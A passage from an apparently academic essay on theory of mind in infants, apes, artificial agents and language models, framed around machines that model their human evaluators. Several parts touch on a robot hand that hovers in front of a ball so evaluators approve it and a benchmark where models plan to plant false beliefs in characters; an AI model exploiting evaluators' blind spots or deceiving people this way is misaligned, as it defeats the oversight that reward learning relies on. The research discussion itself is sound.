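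The agents moved through mazes on 11-by-11 grids, each with walls and four coloured objects. Each agent had a favourite object. After watching one episode, ToMnet could predict which object an agent would go for in a new maze. In a harder version, a fifth of the agents were penalised heavily for every step and usually took the nearest object. If an agent made a long detour to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere in the maze. If the agent took the nearest object, ToMnet's predictions were less confident, and it tended to predict that the agent would take the nearest one again. ToMnet was not programmed to distinguish a preference for an object from a reluctance to travel far.

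Among agents that could see but had no memory, ToMnet also separated two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. One group explored by following the left-hand wall and the other by following the right-hand wall.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then occasionally swapped objects when an agent couldn't see them. At first the agent behaved as if it still believed its favourite object was in the old place. They report that ToMnet learned to account for this, and that they could also train it to predict the agents' beliefs explicitly. They could check those predictions because they had trained the agents to estimate where the objects were, but evaluators provide no such direct readout of their beliefs.

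ToMnet's predictions depend on the agents it is trained on. When trained on agents that nearly always made the same move, it predicted more erratic agents less well than a network trained on erratic ones did. ToMnet also received the whole maze as input, whereas a machine often has no information about what an evaluator is looking at. The experiments show that a network can learn a useful model of other agents without a hand-built theory of their psychology, though the agents were artificial and much simpler than people.

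A more recent alternative predicts behaviour without modelling beliefs or desires. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, start from the observation that much everyday behaviour follows routines. A driver can predict that a pedestrian will finish crossing the road without knowing where she is going. In their method, ROTE, a language model writes many short programs that might have produced the moves it has seen. ROTE weights each program by how well it fits those moves, then runs the best ones to predict what comes next.

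The weighting is again Bayesian. Each program predicts one action at each step, and ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the small remainder ε equally among the other actions. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, the observed action has a probability of 0.9 under a program that predicted it and 0.02 under one that didn't. Each error therefore cuts a program's weight 45-fold relative to a program that got that step right.

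Jha and colleagues had ten people act out ten routines in a grid world, such as patrolling the edge or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of someone's play and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the players' next moves about as accurately as the observers did. It also did better than AutoToM, a form of inverse planning in which a language model proposes the possible beliefs and goals. The observers were still better at predicting some routines, including moving the pink blocks.

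The test favoured programs because the researchers had asked the players to follow routines. Jha and colleagues also used simulated household chores, where the agent could see only part of its surroundings. In that setting, forcing the programs into a fixed set of states made the predictions worse. They suggest inverse planning may suit such cases better.

Some evaluators do work like this, though. The written instructions that Hopper's contractors followed would fit into a two-line program that predicted most of their choices. Adding their beliefs and desires would barely improve the predictions unless something went wrong with the video.

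Jha and colleagues note that ROTE predicts only actions, but add that if beliefs are dispositions to act, as some philosophers hold, then inferring a program's internal states and the rules for moving between them serves the same purpose as inferring beliefs. Someone who thinks a belief is more than a disposition won't accept this, and it is unclear which state in a two-line program would be the contractor's belief.

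### The same verdicts from different minds

Armstrong and Mindermann raised a more general difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and on how she gets from her wants to her actions, including the mistakes she makes. We observe only the behaviour. Any behaviour that would result from pursuing a goal perfectly would also result from pursuing the opposite goal and always choosing the worst means to it, or from having no goals and acting purely out of habit. No amount of further observation can decide between these explanations, because all three imply the same behaviour in every situation.

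Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account also fails, because the absurd accounts are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. An accurate description of a person's biases is long and complicated, so the true account may well be less simple than "she wants exactly what she gets".

Suppose an evaluator keeps approving clips of the hand hovering in front of the ball. She may want grasps and mistake the hovering for a grasp. She may like hovering hands and see the clips correctly. Or she may dislike hovering hands and confuse the two buttons. A machine can predict her verdicts whichever explanation is true, but doing what she wants depends on the explanation. If the first is true, the machine should grasp the ball, and if the second is true, it should keep the hand in front of the ball.

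The same difficulty was hidden in the kitchen example. A guest who wanted tea and knew where things were was as likely to open the left cupboard as a guest who wanted coffee and had the cupboards mixed up. The observer favoured the first explanation only because he already assumed that guests usually know where things are. The guest's second act helped because he also assumed that she had noticed the tea and hadn't changed her mind.

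People nevertheless work out one another's wants and mistakes all the time. The natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that shared assumptions about what people are like make this possible. Some of these assumptions appear in infancy. Ho and colleagues describe a study in which infants of nine and twelve months watched a figure detour around an area hidden from the infants' view. The infants were more surprised if the area turned out to contain no obstacle. They seem to have already expected others to take an efficient route to a goal. If we give a machine that assumption, we can rule out the possibility that an evaluator always chooses the worst means to her ends. If we add that people can't see through hands, and that people who set up a grasping task usually want grasps, the obvious explanation is that she made a mistake.

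Even the test with the white lines relies on an assumption of this kind, that the lines changed what she saw but not what she wanted, though few people would dispute it.

This reply doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, because they claim only that behaviour is not enough without assumptions about the person. In practice, common assumptions work well for hovering hands but less well for an evaluator who prefers long answers. She may value thoroughness and be right that the long answers are more thorough, or she may mistakenly treat length as a sign of thoroughness. She may also just like having plenty to read. All three explanations are ordinary, and a machine that picked one because it was more common would often be wrong about such an evaluator.

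### Whose attribution is it?

Suppose the assumptions are good, and a machine calculates that an evaluator probably believes the hand is holding the ball. A designer defined the variable called "belief", listed its possible values and specified how it affects approval. We might therefore say that the designer attributes beliefs to evaluators, and that the machine only calculates probabilities.

This objection has some merit. The evaluator in the grasping calculation could be replaced with a pressure sensor that lights up for 90 per cent of real grasps, and for 10 per cent of failures when it is clean or 80 per cent when it is dirty. The numbers would be exactly the same, but nobody would say that the machine attributes a belief to the sensor. The calculation needs only an error rate that depends on the view.

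The kitchen calculation is harder to dismiss in this way, because the same belief leads to different acts depending on what the guest wants, and an estimate of her belief carries over to new situations. If she thinks the tea is on the right, she will go to the right when she wants tea tomorrow, and if a friend asks for some, she will send the friend there too. We couldn't predict any of this just from how often she opens the wrong cupboard.

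It isn't decisive, either, that somebody else supplied the general scheme. If infants are born expecting others to pursue goals efficiently, they didn't devise that expectation, but we still say it is the child who thinks Grandma is looking for her glasses. Similarly, a designer may supply the idea that evaluators have beliefs, while the machine concludes that a particular evaluator thinks she has seen a grasp in a clip the designer may never have watched.

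A useful question is what the machine infers from the evidence and what it can do with the result. Christiano and colleagues fixed the judge's error rate at 10 per cent, so the machine does not infer it from anything the judge does. In Lang and Forré's main theory, the machine infers what the evaluator wants but must be given what she believes. An inverse planner can estimate both, but only from possibilities its designer listed. If the list contains only "she thinks it is a grasp" and "she thinks it is not", the planner cannot conclude that she had stopped watching and was approving everything because she wanted to go home.

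## Could a machine predict its evaluators without attributing any mental states?

In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Hans answer questions by tapping his hoof. He added numbers, spelled words and worked out the day of the week for a given date. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him patiently and rewarded right answers with carrots. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that showed how Hans produced his answers.

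Pfungst varied what the questioner knew. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly 98 per cent of the time when the questioner knew it, and 8 per cent when nobody present could see the card. In another series, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer.

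Pfungst also varied what the horse could see. He fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand to one side. Hans gave two right answers in the 35 tests where he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and was right 89 per cent of the time in the 56 where he managed to.

Hans was responding to the questioners' posture. After asking a question, they bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing this. Once Pfungst knew the signals, he could make Hans tap any number. He asked for 13, stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20.

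Pfungst thinks the carrots taught Hans to do this. During Hans's lessons, the words he heard and the objects in front of him kept changing, but von Osten always straightened up at the right number, and Hans got a carrot if he stopped then. Hans had therefore learned a very accurate evaluator model. He could tell from the way a man held his head whether stopping at that moment would earn a reward.

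Hans's answers depended on what the questioner believed. A man who wrongly thought that 7 and 5 make 13 would have straightened up at the thirteenth tap, and Hans would have stopped there. Hans needed only to see that movement, though someone who saw only the taps might have concluded that he knew about the man's mistake. When he couldn't see the movement, the questioner's beliefs made no difference to him. When Pfungst stooped to write a note, Hans started tapping although nobody had asked him anything. He could connect what a person knew or wanted with what that person would do only through a sign that had previously been followed by a reward of carrots.

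### From Sarah to Maxi

Premack and Woodruff (1978) tested whether a chimpanzee could do better. They showed fourteen-year-old Sarah 30-second videos of a man trying to get bananas that were out of reach, for example hanging from the ceiling. The trainer stopped the video near the end, gave Sarah two photographs in a box and left the room so he couldn't give the answer away as von Osten had. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution 21 times out of 24, and all three mistakes were on the same problem. In later tests, she chose a key for a man locked in a cage and a burning wick for a man shivering beside a broken heater.

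Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the man, namely that he wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They considered two other explanations. Sarah might have been completing familiar sequences of events, or choosing what she would do herself in the man's place. To test the second, they had her choose between solutions and mishaps for two actors, her favourite trainer and a man she didn't seem to like. She chose the solution eight times out of eight for the trainer but only twice out of eight for the other man, so she wasn't simply choosing what she would have done.

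This shows that it mattered to Sarah who the man was, but not that she attributed knowledge to him. Premack and Woodruff also tried to find out whether she would expect a young child to know less than an adult. She chose the correct photograph five times out of six for both the child and the adult, and they realised afterwards that a child of four and a half could do all six tasks.

A more basic difficulty was that Sarah could have chosen the right photographs from her knowledge of cages and heaters, since a key opens a locked cage whatever the prisoner thinks. In replies to the paper, the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman each suggested testing a case in which the person has a false belief, so that what he will do differs from what the facts alone would suggest. As Bloom and German (2000) explain the reasoning, a subject who predicts his action correctly understands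 that his mental state, rather than the state of the world, causes it.

Wimmer and Perner turned this suggestion into an experiment with children in 1983. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. Maxi comes back for his chocolate, and the child being tested has to say where he will look. The study used two such stories. According to its abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the children aged three to four pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explained only about a fifth of the errors in the four-to-six group.

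Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2023) report that later studies confirm that children younger than four or five typically answer with the chocolate's real location. But a child who has some idea of false belief could still answer wrongly because, as Bloom and German point out, she also has to follow two characters through a story and remember where the chocolate was and where it is now. Researchers have therefore devised versions that need no words. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) discusses an experiment in which great apes passed one of these versions, which measured where they looked as they anticipated what a person would do.

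*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reports another experiment, in which apes could help a man who was trying to open the wrong box. If he had reason to believe that his object was in that box, they tended to choose the other box, where the object really was. If he didn't know where it was, they chose at random. This difference makes their behaviour hard to explain by a simple rule about ignorance.

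### A rule about behaviour for every rule about minds

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that experiments of this kind can never settle the question. They discuss a study in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food that an experimenter hides in one of two cups. The subordinate goes for the food more readily if the dominant didn't see it being hidden. A natural explanation is that the subordinate thinks, "He didn't see it, so he doesn't know where it is."

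A chimpanzee can't observe what a dominant chimpanzee sees or knows. She has to infer it from things she can observe, such as whether the dominant was there and facing the food. If she had noticed that animals who were there and facing the food usually go for it, and that others usually don't, she could predict the dominant's behaviour directly. Any chimpanzee who reasons about the dominant's mind must already have the information this simpler rule uses, so that reasoning adds nothing to her predictions.

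Further controls have the same problem. The researchers who designed the competition also had one dominant watch them hide the food, then replaced him with another who hadn't been there. The subordinate was bolder with the newcomer. She may have thought the newcomer didn't know where the food was, or she may have followed the rule that animals who weren't present when the food was hidden don't go for it.

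A child could also predict where Maxi will look without attributing a belief to him. People generally look for a thing where they last put it, so a child who knew only this rule would point to the blue cupboard. A reward model that predicts approval for the hovering robot hand relies on the same kind of rule.

One natural reply is that predicting from behaviour alone takes too many rules. There may be six signs that somebody has seen where the food is (she was facing it, she put it there and so on) and five things she might then do, such as fetching it or guarding it. Linking every sign directly to every action takes 30 rules. Linking the signs to one intermediate state, "she knows where it is", and that state to the actions takes only 11. The intermediate state also extends to new cases, because a seventh sign needs only one new rule to connect it with all five actions.

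Povinelli and Vonk accept that animals have intermediate states and that an imaginary set of observations could favour mental ones, but they deny that the actual observations of chimpanzees do. A chimpanzee's intermediate state might be a broad category of behaviour, such as "the kind of animal that goes for the food", which would remove the need for just as many rules as the idea of knowledge would. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, argues that appeals to simplicity can support either side, since nobody has shown that using a theory of mind takes less intelligence than the alternatives.

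Their argument shows only that a test can't separate mindreading from behaviour-reading if the subject could already have learned how others behave in the situation the test uses. It doesn't show that chimpanzees or people lack a theory of mind, and Povinelli and Vonk think that people have one in addition to an older system for classifying behaviour.

### The goggles test

The solution is to find a situation where the subject knows what somebody can see but has never observed how anybody behaves in it. Heyes proposed doing this with goggles. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs, one with red rims and one with blue. She can see through only one pair, and the colours are swapped for half the animals. She never sees anyone else wear them.

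She then learns a separate game. One trainer watches an assistant hide food in one of four containers while another trainer is out of the room. Each trainer then points to a container, and the chimpanzee gets the food if she follows the one who watched. Once she has learned this, the experimenters mix in a few trials where both trainers stay in the room, each wearing one of the two pairs of goggles. From outside, the goggles differ only in the colour of their rims. If she follows the trainer whose goggles she could see through, she can't be relying on how people in red goggles usually behave, because she has never met any. The experimenters don't reward her for choosing either trainer in these trials, so she can't learn the answer during the test.

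Povinelli and Vonk recommend a version with buckets worn over the head. They say that for it to work, the sign of what another individual can see must be arbitrary, and the subject must never have observed others acting in connection with it.

Researchers have since run several such experiments. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Meltzoff and Brooks with 18-month-old infants. Some infants wore a blindfold that looked opaque but was see-through, and others wore an ordinary one. When an adult in a blindfold turned towards a toy, the infants who had worn the see-through kind were more likely to look where she was facing. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* summarises a similar experiment by Senju and colleagues, in which an actor watched a puppet hide an object, then wore the blindfold while the puppet took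 the object away. Infants who had experienced the blindfold as opaque expected her to act as if the object were still there.

The results with apes are more mixed. In an experiment by Karg and colleagues, chimpanzees preferred to steal food from under a lid they knew was opaque from a person's side. But their experience with masks didn't affect whether they followed a person's gaze. In a later study by Kano and colleagues, some apes learned that a barrier was see-through from close up, while others learned that it was opaque. They then watched a video in which a man stood behind the barrier while someone else moved an object. The apes that had learned the barrier was opaque were more likely to look towards the place where the man would wrongly search.

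Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 dogs and found no sign of this ability. In their first experiment, they put a clear screen in one tunnel and an opaque one in another. When an experimenter made chopping sounds from behind the tunnels, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel they could see her through, so they remembered which was which. But they were no more likely to follow her gaze when she looked through the clear screen than through the opaque one. In a second experiment, the dogs didn't prefer to steal a treat from the place the opaque screen hid from her. Living closely with people is therefore not enough for an animal to pass the test.

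Andrews objects that the experiment Povinelli and Vonk propose is open to their own criticism. A chimpanzee who puts the opaque bucket on her head learns about seeing, but she also learns that she stops responding to gestures while wearing it. She might then expect others wearing it to stop responding too, without thinking about what they can see. Andrews would rather test whether animals look for explanations of odd behaviour than whether they can predict what somebody will do.

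This objection works quite well against the bucket version but less well against Kano's experiment. In that experiment, the apes had to predict where a man would search for an object that someone had moved without his knowledge. Standing behind a barrier had not given them any experience of searching in the wrong place, so they would have needed some further idea to connect the barrier with the search.

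That idea might still not be an idea of a mental state. An ape might learn, in purely geometrical terms, that one barrier leaves a clear line between a person's eyes and an object while another blocks it. Lonardo and colleagues reply that the barriers are opaque or transparent only relative to an eye that looks from a particular side, so the subject must at least have learned something about seeing. But it isn't obvious how much an animal has to understand about seeing to count as attributing a mental state.

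### Tracking what somebody has seen

Call (2001) suggests that chimpanzees know more about seeing than a list of cues would give them, but that this knowledge need not amount to understanding mental states. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly develop such a position in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013). In their account, a person "encounters" an object when it is close enough and nothing opaque stands between it and her eyes. She then "registers" it in the place where she last encountered it, even if someone moves it while she is away. If she wants it, she will act as if it were still there.

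A child who tracked only these relations would correctly predict that Maxi will go to the blue cupboard. She could also pass the goggles test, since she would learn that opaque goggles prevent encounters. Registration is more than a category of behaviour, because it lasts when the person is doing nothing relevant and it can be wrong. But it is simpler than belief, since it connects a person only with an object and a place, and leaves out how the person thinks of the object.

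Attributing beliefs helps explain the behaviour of somebody who doesn't realise that two things are the same. An evaluator who has used two assistants, Wren and Otter, may trust Wren and distrust Otter without knowing that they are the same program. Somebody who attributes beliefs to her can explain why she approves an answer from Wren and rejects the same answer from Otter. In a minimal theory of mind, she has encountered one program, and her opposite reactions to it make no sense. Butterfill and Apperly therefore use mistakes about identity to distinguish a minimal theory of mind from a full one.

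In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) gave artificial agents a simplified version of the chimpanzees' competition for food. They placed a subordinate agent, a dominant agent and a piece of food on a grid. Each agent had a 180-degree field of view. The subordinate earned 1,000 points for eating the food outside the dominant's view and lost 1,000 for eating it in view. It also lost a tenth of a point for every step.

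After 20 million steps of training, the most successful version took the food about 93 per cent of the time when the dominant couldn't see it, and left it alone 99 per cent of the time when the dominant could. In three of the four versions, the researchers could also probe the network to recover whether the dominant saw the food.

The agents represented what the dominant could see in a sense, since the probe found that information. But their points came from the rules of the game, not from anything the dominant did. If the researchers had replaced the dominant with a lamp that lit the half of the grid in front of it, and had penalised eating in the light, the agents could have learned exactly the same behaviour. The probe would then have found whether the food was lit. The task did not require the agents to use this information for anything else, such as predicting where the dominant would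 later look for the food.

Labash and colleagues are cautious about their result. They point out that their agents trained on thousands of episodes of the same task, whereas the chimpanzees had no training on theirs, and they call what the agents achieved "level 0" perspective taking. The original experiments also used obstacles to hide food from the dominant chimpanzee. The simulation had none, so the agents never had to work out how a barrier affects what another agent can see.

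### A test for evaluator models

The same reasoning gives a test for a machine's model of its evaluators. A researcher changes only what the evaluator can see or what she knows, in a way that never occurred in training, and asks the machine to predict her verdict.

Suppose a table-wiping robot has learned from people who approve if they see a clean table and disapprove if they notice a stain. A researcher gives the robot two new camera filters. It can see stains through the amber-rimmed filter but not through the violet-rimmed one, and the colours are reversed for half the robots tested. An evaluator then inspects tables while wearing glasses made from the same filters. No evaluator in the robot's training wore coloured glasses.

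| What the evaluator does | Behaviour-reader predicts | Mindreader predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at a stained table through amber-rimmed glasses | She disapproves | She disapproves |
| Looks at the same table through violet-rimmed glasses | She disapproves | She approves |
| Sees the stain, then puts on violet-rimmed glasses | She disapproves | She disapproves |
| Looks at a clean table through violet-rimmed glasses | She approves | She approves |

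The behaviour-reader relies on the state of the table, because that is what has gone with approval before. Unfamiliar glasses might make it less confident, but it has no reason to treat the two colours differently. A mindreader uses what it has learned about the filters to work out that the evaluator can't see the stain in the second case, and so predicts approval. The third case detects a machine that considers only what the evaluator can currently see. It would predict approval because it would not expect her to remember the stain.

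The researcher should look at these cases separately instead of at overall accuracy. If the second case made up one in 20 of the tests, a perfect behaviour-reader would still be right 95 per cent of the time. She should also check that the robot remembers which filter hides stains, as Lonardo and colleagues did with their dogs, and withhold feedback on its predictions during the test. An evaluator who sees a stain may lean towards it or hesitate, and the robot could use these cues, as Hans did. It should therefore see the same recording of the evaluator each time, with only the colour of the rims changed.

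A standard reward model can't be tested this way, because its input includes the behaviour it scores but nothing about the evaluator. An engineer would have to add a description of what the evaluator can see, or test the agent's policy instead. It is hard to find a situation that is new to a language model, because its training data includes many stories about people who missed something.

Failing the test would not prove that a machine reads only behaviour. Heyes argues that chimpanzees who begged from people who couldn't see them may have had the concept of seeing but not realised that it mattered in the task. She suggests first training the animals on several different contrasts between seeing and not seeing. A robot might need examples of evaluators whose view was blocked by something familiar, such as a vase or a closed door, before it used what it knew about the new filters.

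A robot that passed would have done something Hans could not, but several explanations of its success would remain. It might put the violet filter over its own camera and use its evaluator model to predict what people would say about the clean-looking table in the picture. This resembles the suggestion that Sarah put herself in the man's place. Some philosophers think that people understand one another largely this way, so it need not count against the robot. To get the third case right, though, the robot would also have to keep a record of what the evaluator had already seen, separate from its own view of the table.

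A minimal theory of mind would be enough for all four cases. The robot only needs to track whether the evaluator encounters the stain and whether she registers it, not how she thinks about it. To test whether the robot attributes beliefs in the full sense, a researcher would have to add a case where the evaluator makes a mistake about identity, such as inspecting one table twice and believing it is two different tables.

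All four cases also assume that the evaluator wants clean tables. The robot could predict every verdict correctly without knowing why she minds stains, or that she would mind them less on a workbench. When she puts on the violet glasses, the same prediction could lead it to tell her that she has missed a stain or to stop scrubbing.

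## Do language models track what other people believe?

If language models already keep track of what people believe, training on evaluators' approval can build on that ability. Researchers first tested for it with the kind of stories psychologists use to test it in children.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks. Half resembled the story of Maxi's chocolate. In the other half, someone finds a container with the wrong label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model had to complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and another about what she tells a friend she has found. GPT-4 completed the first with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate" almost every time.

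A model could get this right by assuming that characters in such stories are always wrong. Kosinski therefore added three controls to each story in which the character is right, for instance because she has looked in the bag. He also reversed all four versions, swapping the popcorn and the chocolate. A model solved a task only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies with less strict scoring. The older GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 60 per cent without the controls but only 20 per cent with them.

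Kosinski had posted a first version of the paper before he added these controls. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two stories from it, changed small details and gave them to GPT-3.5. When the bag was made of transparent plastic, the model still put the probability that Sam believed it was full of chocolate at 95 per cent. The figure was 98 per cent when Sam couldn't read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In the other story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 was 99 per cent confident that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it himself. (The story did add, rather confusingly, that neither man knew what had happened while they were away.)

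Ullman thinks we shouldn't average such failures with the successes. If a program correctly answers 100 questions from the times tables but can't multiply 213 by 261, it would be odd to give it 99 per cent for multiplication, because it has probably memorised the tables.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail the plastic bag task because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for this by changing the story in small steps. Models often failed to infer that somebody who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that many of the errors went away when the researchers stated this explicitly. This explains the plastic bag error well, but it's harder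 to see how it could explain the error about Mark, who doesn't need to see the cat to know where he put it.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on a broader range of tests. GPT-4 models did as well as people, or better, on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. They did poorly on faux pas, where somebody says something hurtful without realising it, apparently because they avoided committing to a conclusion rather than because they couldn't draw one. LLaMA2 did better than people only on faux pas. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, this success proved illusory, and it may have come from a bias towards answering that people don't know things. GPT-4's results were also uneven on the newly written questions in *ToMBench* (2024), where it scored about 11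 points below people overall but above them on false-belief stories.

### Matching the answers or the method

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that researchers who disagree about whether models have a theory of mind mostly disagree about what having one means. It may mean that a model gives the answers people give, or that it also reaches them by the same computation. Some may add that this computation is a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which the model runs backwards to infer beliefs from actions. Most of the favourable evidence concerns models' answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from altered stories, which researchers use to find out how a model got its answers. For example, Shapira and colleagues, in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested models on a wide range of tasks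 and concluded from failures on altered versions that shallow rules of thumb could explain the successes.

Hu and colleagues compare this with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees its reflection and touches a red dot on its own forehead. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself. This wouldn't show that the test is worthless for children, because we have no reason to think that children pass it that way.

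Results on altered stories are also open to doubt. A story written to trip up a model may require unrelated kinds of reasoning, so a model may fail it for reasons other than an inability to track beliefs. Success on a published story may soon stop being good evidence if the company that runs the model keeps training it on new test items.

It seems too strict to require that a machine work out what an evaluator thinks in the same way people do, if its own method is reliable and general. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested for a coherent model of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not it resembled the human one. GPT-4o came close to people's judgements in a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of actions also often didn't fit the mental states it inferred. This is like saying that a guest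 wants tea and thinks it is in the left cupboard, then predicting that she will open the right one. Either answer might be correct by itself, but someone who gave both would not be using the belief to predict the action.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) reply to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They ask researchers to rule out associative learning in language models, as comparative psychologists try to do with animals, and to rely on many converging experiments rather than one kind of test.

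Riemer and colleagues (2024) instead distinguish predicting what another agent will do from adapting to it. A player may correctly predict that her opponent will play rock again and still not play paper. Questions about stories can only test prediction, because the model never has to act on what it predicts Sam or Maxi will do.

### From stating a belief to using it

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of SimpleToM, a set of short stories by Gu and colleagues, as showing that a model can attribute the right mental state to someone but still make errors in predicting or judging their behaviour. For example, a model might correctly answer that a shopper doesn't know the crisps in the sealed tube she picked up are mouldy, then predict that she will complain to the manager instead of paying. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) reports a related weakness in GPT-4o-mini,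 which had low accuracy when choosing an action that suited what somebody meant.

Several studies from 2026 make the model act. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) has two copies of a model play a word game, which they win by choosing the same word without communicating. Both players always know how much the other has been told. Suppose one copy plays a nurse and the other a chef, and both see the words "syringe", "saucepan", "gloves" and "house". If each knows the other's job, they should choose "gloves", which suits both jobs. If the nurse knows her partner is a chef but he knows nothing about her, she should choose "saucepan", since he has no reason to think of syringes, and he should expect her to do so. If neither knows the other's job, the researchers expect them to choose "house", which is unrelated to either job.

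Each of 14 models played 90 games. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word in one game out of 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on it nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's job. When only one player did, most other models agreed on it in only 20 to 30 per cent of games, usually because that player chose a word that the other had no reason to choose. When neither player knew the other's job, almost all the models failed without a prompt to think about what their partner knew, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled. Even with the prompt, most models agreed in only 10 to 30 per cent of games. In their written reasoning, the models often treated something that only one player knew as if both knew it.

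The case where only one player knows the other's job is the most informative. If the nurse treats her own knowledge as shared, she will choose "gloves", and if she follows her own associations, she will choose "syringe". The case where neither knows is less clear, because a chef who sees "syringe" on the list might guess that his partner works in a hospital. Choosing another word therefore isn't always a failure to track what the partner knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning. The scores depend only on which words the players chose, but having written the scenarios may have helped it find the intended word.

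*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the false-belief test by asking a model to produce a given belief in somebody else. The model had to do this by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, it could put the clock there while she watches, send her out, and then move the clock. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Olivia thinks the clock is in the cupboard. Some combined up to three goals that had to hold at once.

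GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Claude models were tested on 600 such tasks, and 40 people did 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent and was the only model to do better than the people, though its results varied more than theirs between settings, such as a hospital or a wedding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of producing a false belief were about an eighth of the odds of correctly answering questions about a story with the same outcome. For example, if it answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly, it would produce the belief only about 33 per cent of the time. GPT-5 showed no clear difference between the two.

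All the models were better at producing true beliefs in others than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider encouraging for alignment. But so were the human participants, and deceiving someone is harder when you also have to control what they don't see. The result gives no reason to think the models were reluctant to deceive.

The characters in these tasks do nothing unless the model moves them, and they believe whatever they last saw. A model can therefore solve the tasks by tracking who has seen what and planning accordingly. In Butterfill and Apperly's terms, this is tracking registration, though the model must also track what characters register about one another. Unlike these characters, real evaluators forget things, draw their own conclusions and get suspicious when someone repeatedly sends them out of the room.

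### Playing against somebody who adapts

Researchers can use economic games to test whether a player adapts to an opponent who is also adapting. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. Models and people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that anticipated how they would respond to it. In some runs, the researchers first asked the model to predict the employer's choice, then used that prediction to choose the model's move.

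| Model | Points per round, ordinary prompt | Points per round, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | about chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. All the others earned less.

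Good prediction can't be the whole explanation for why the models earned more when they thought about the employer. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than a coin toss and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned far more than before. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from no longer repeating the same action.

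Sohail and colleagues also tested which kind of reasoning best reproduced each player's choices. One candidate ignored the opponent and learned only which action had worked. Another predicted the opponent from its past choices, and a third also considered how the player's own choice would affect the opponent's next one. The third matched people's choices most closely. In a separate game of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit opponents of different sophistication, and it did better than people.

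These results make it hard to argue that language models only retell familiar stories. But the opponent was always a program, although the researchers told the human players it was a person. To succeed, a player had to learn how the opponent's next move depended on the player's own moves. That dependence existed whether or not the opponent had beliefs, so we can't tell from the best-fitting formula whether GPT-5 attributed beliefs to it.

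### Forecasting what a person will do

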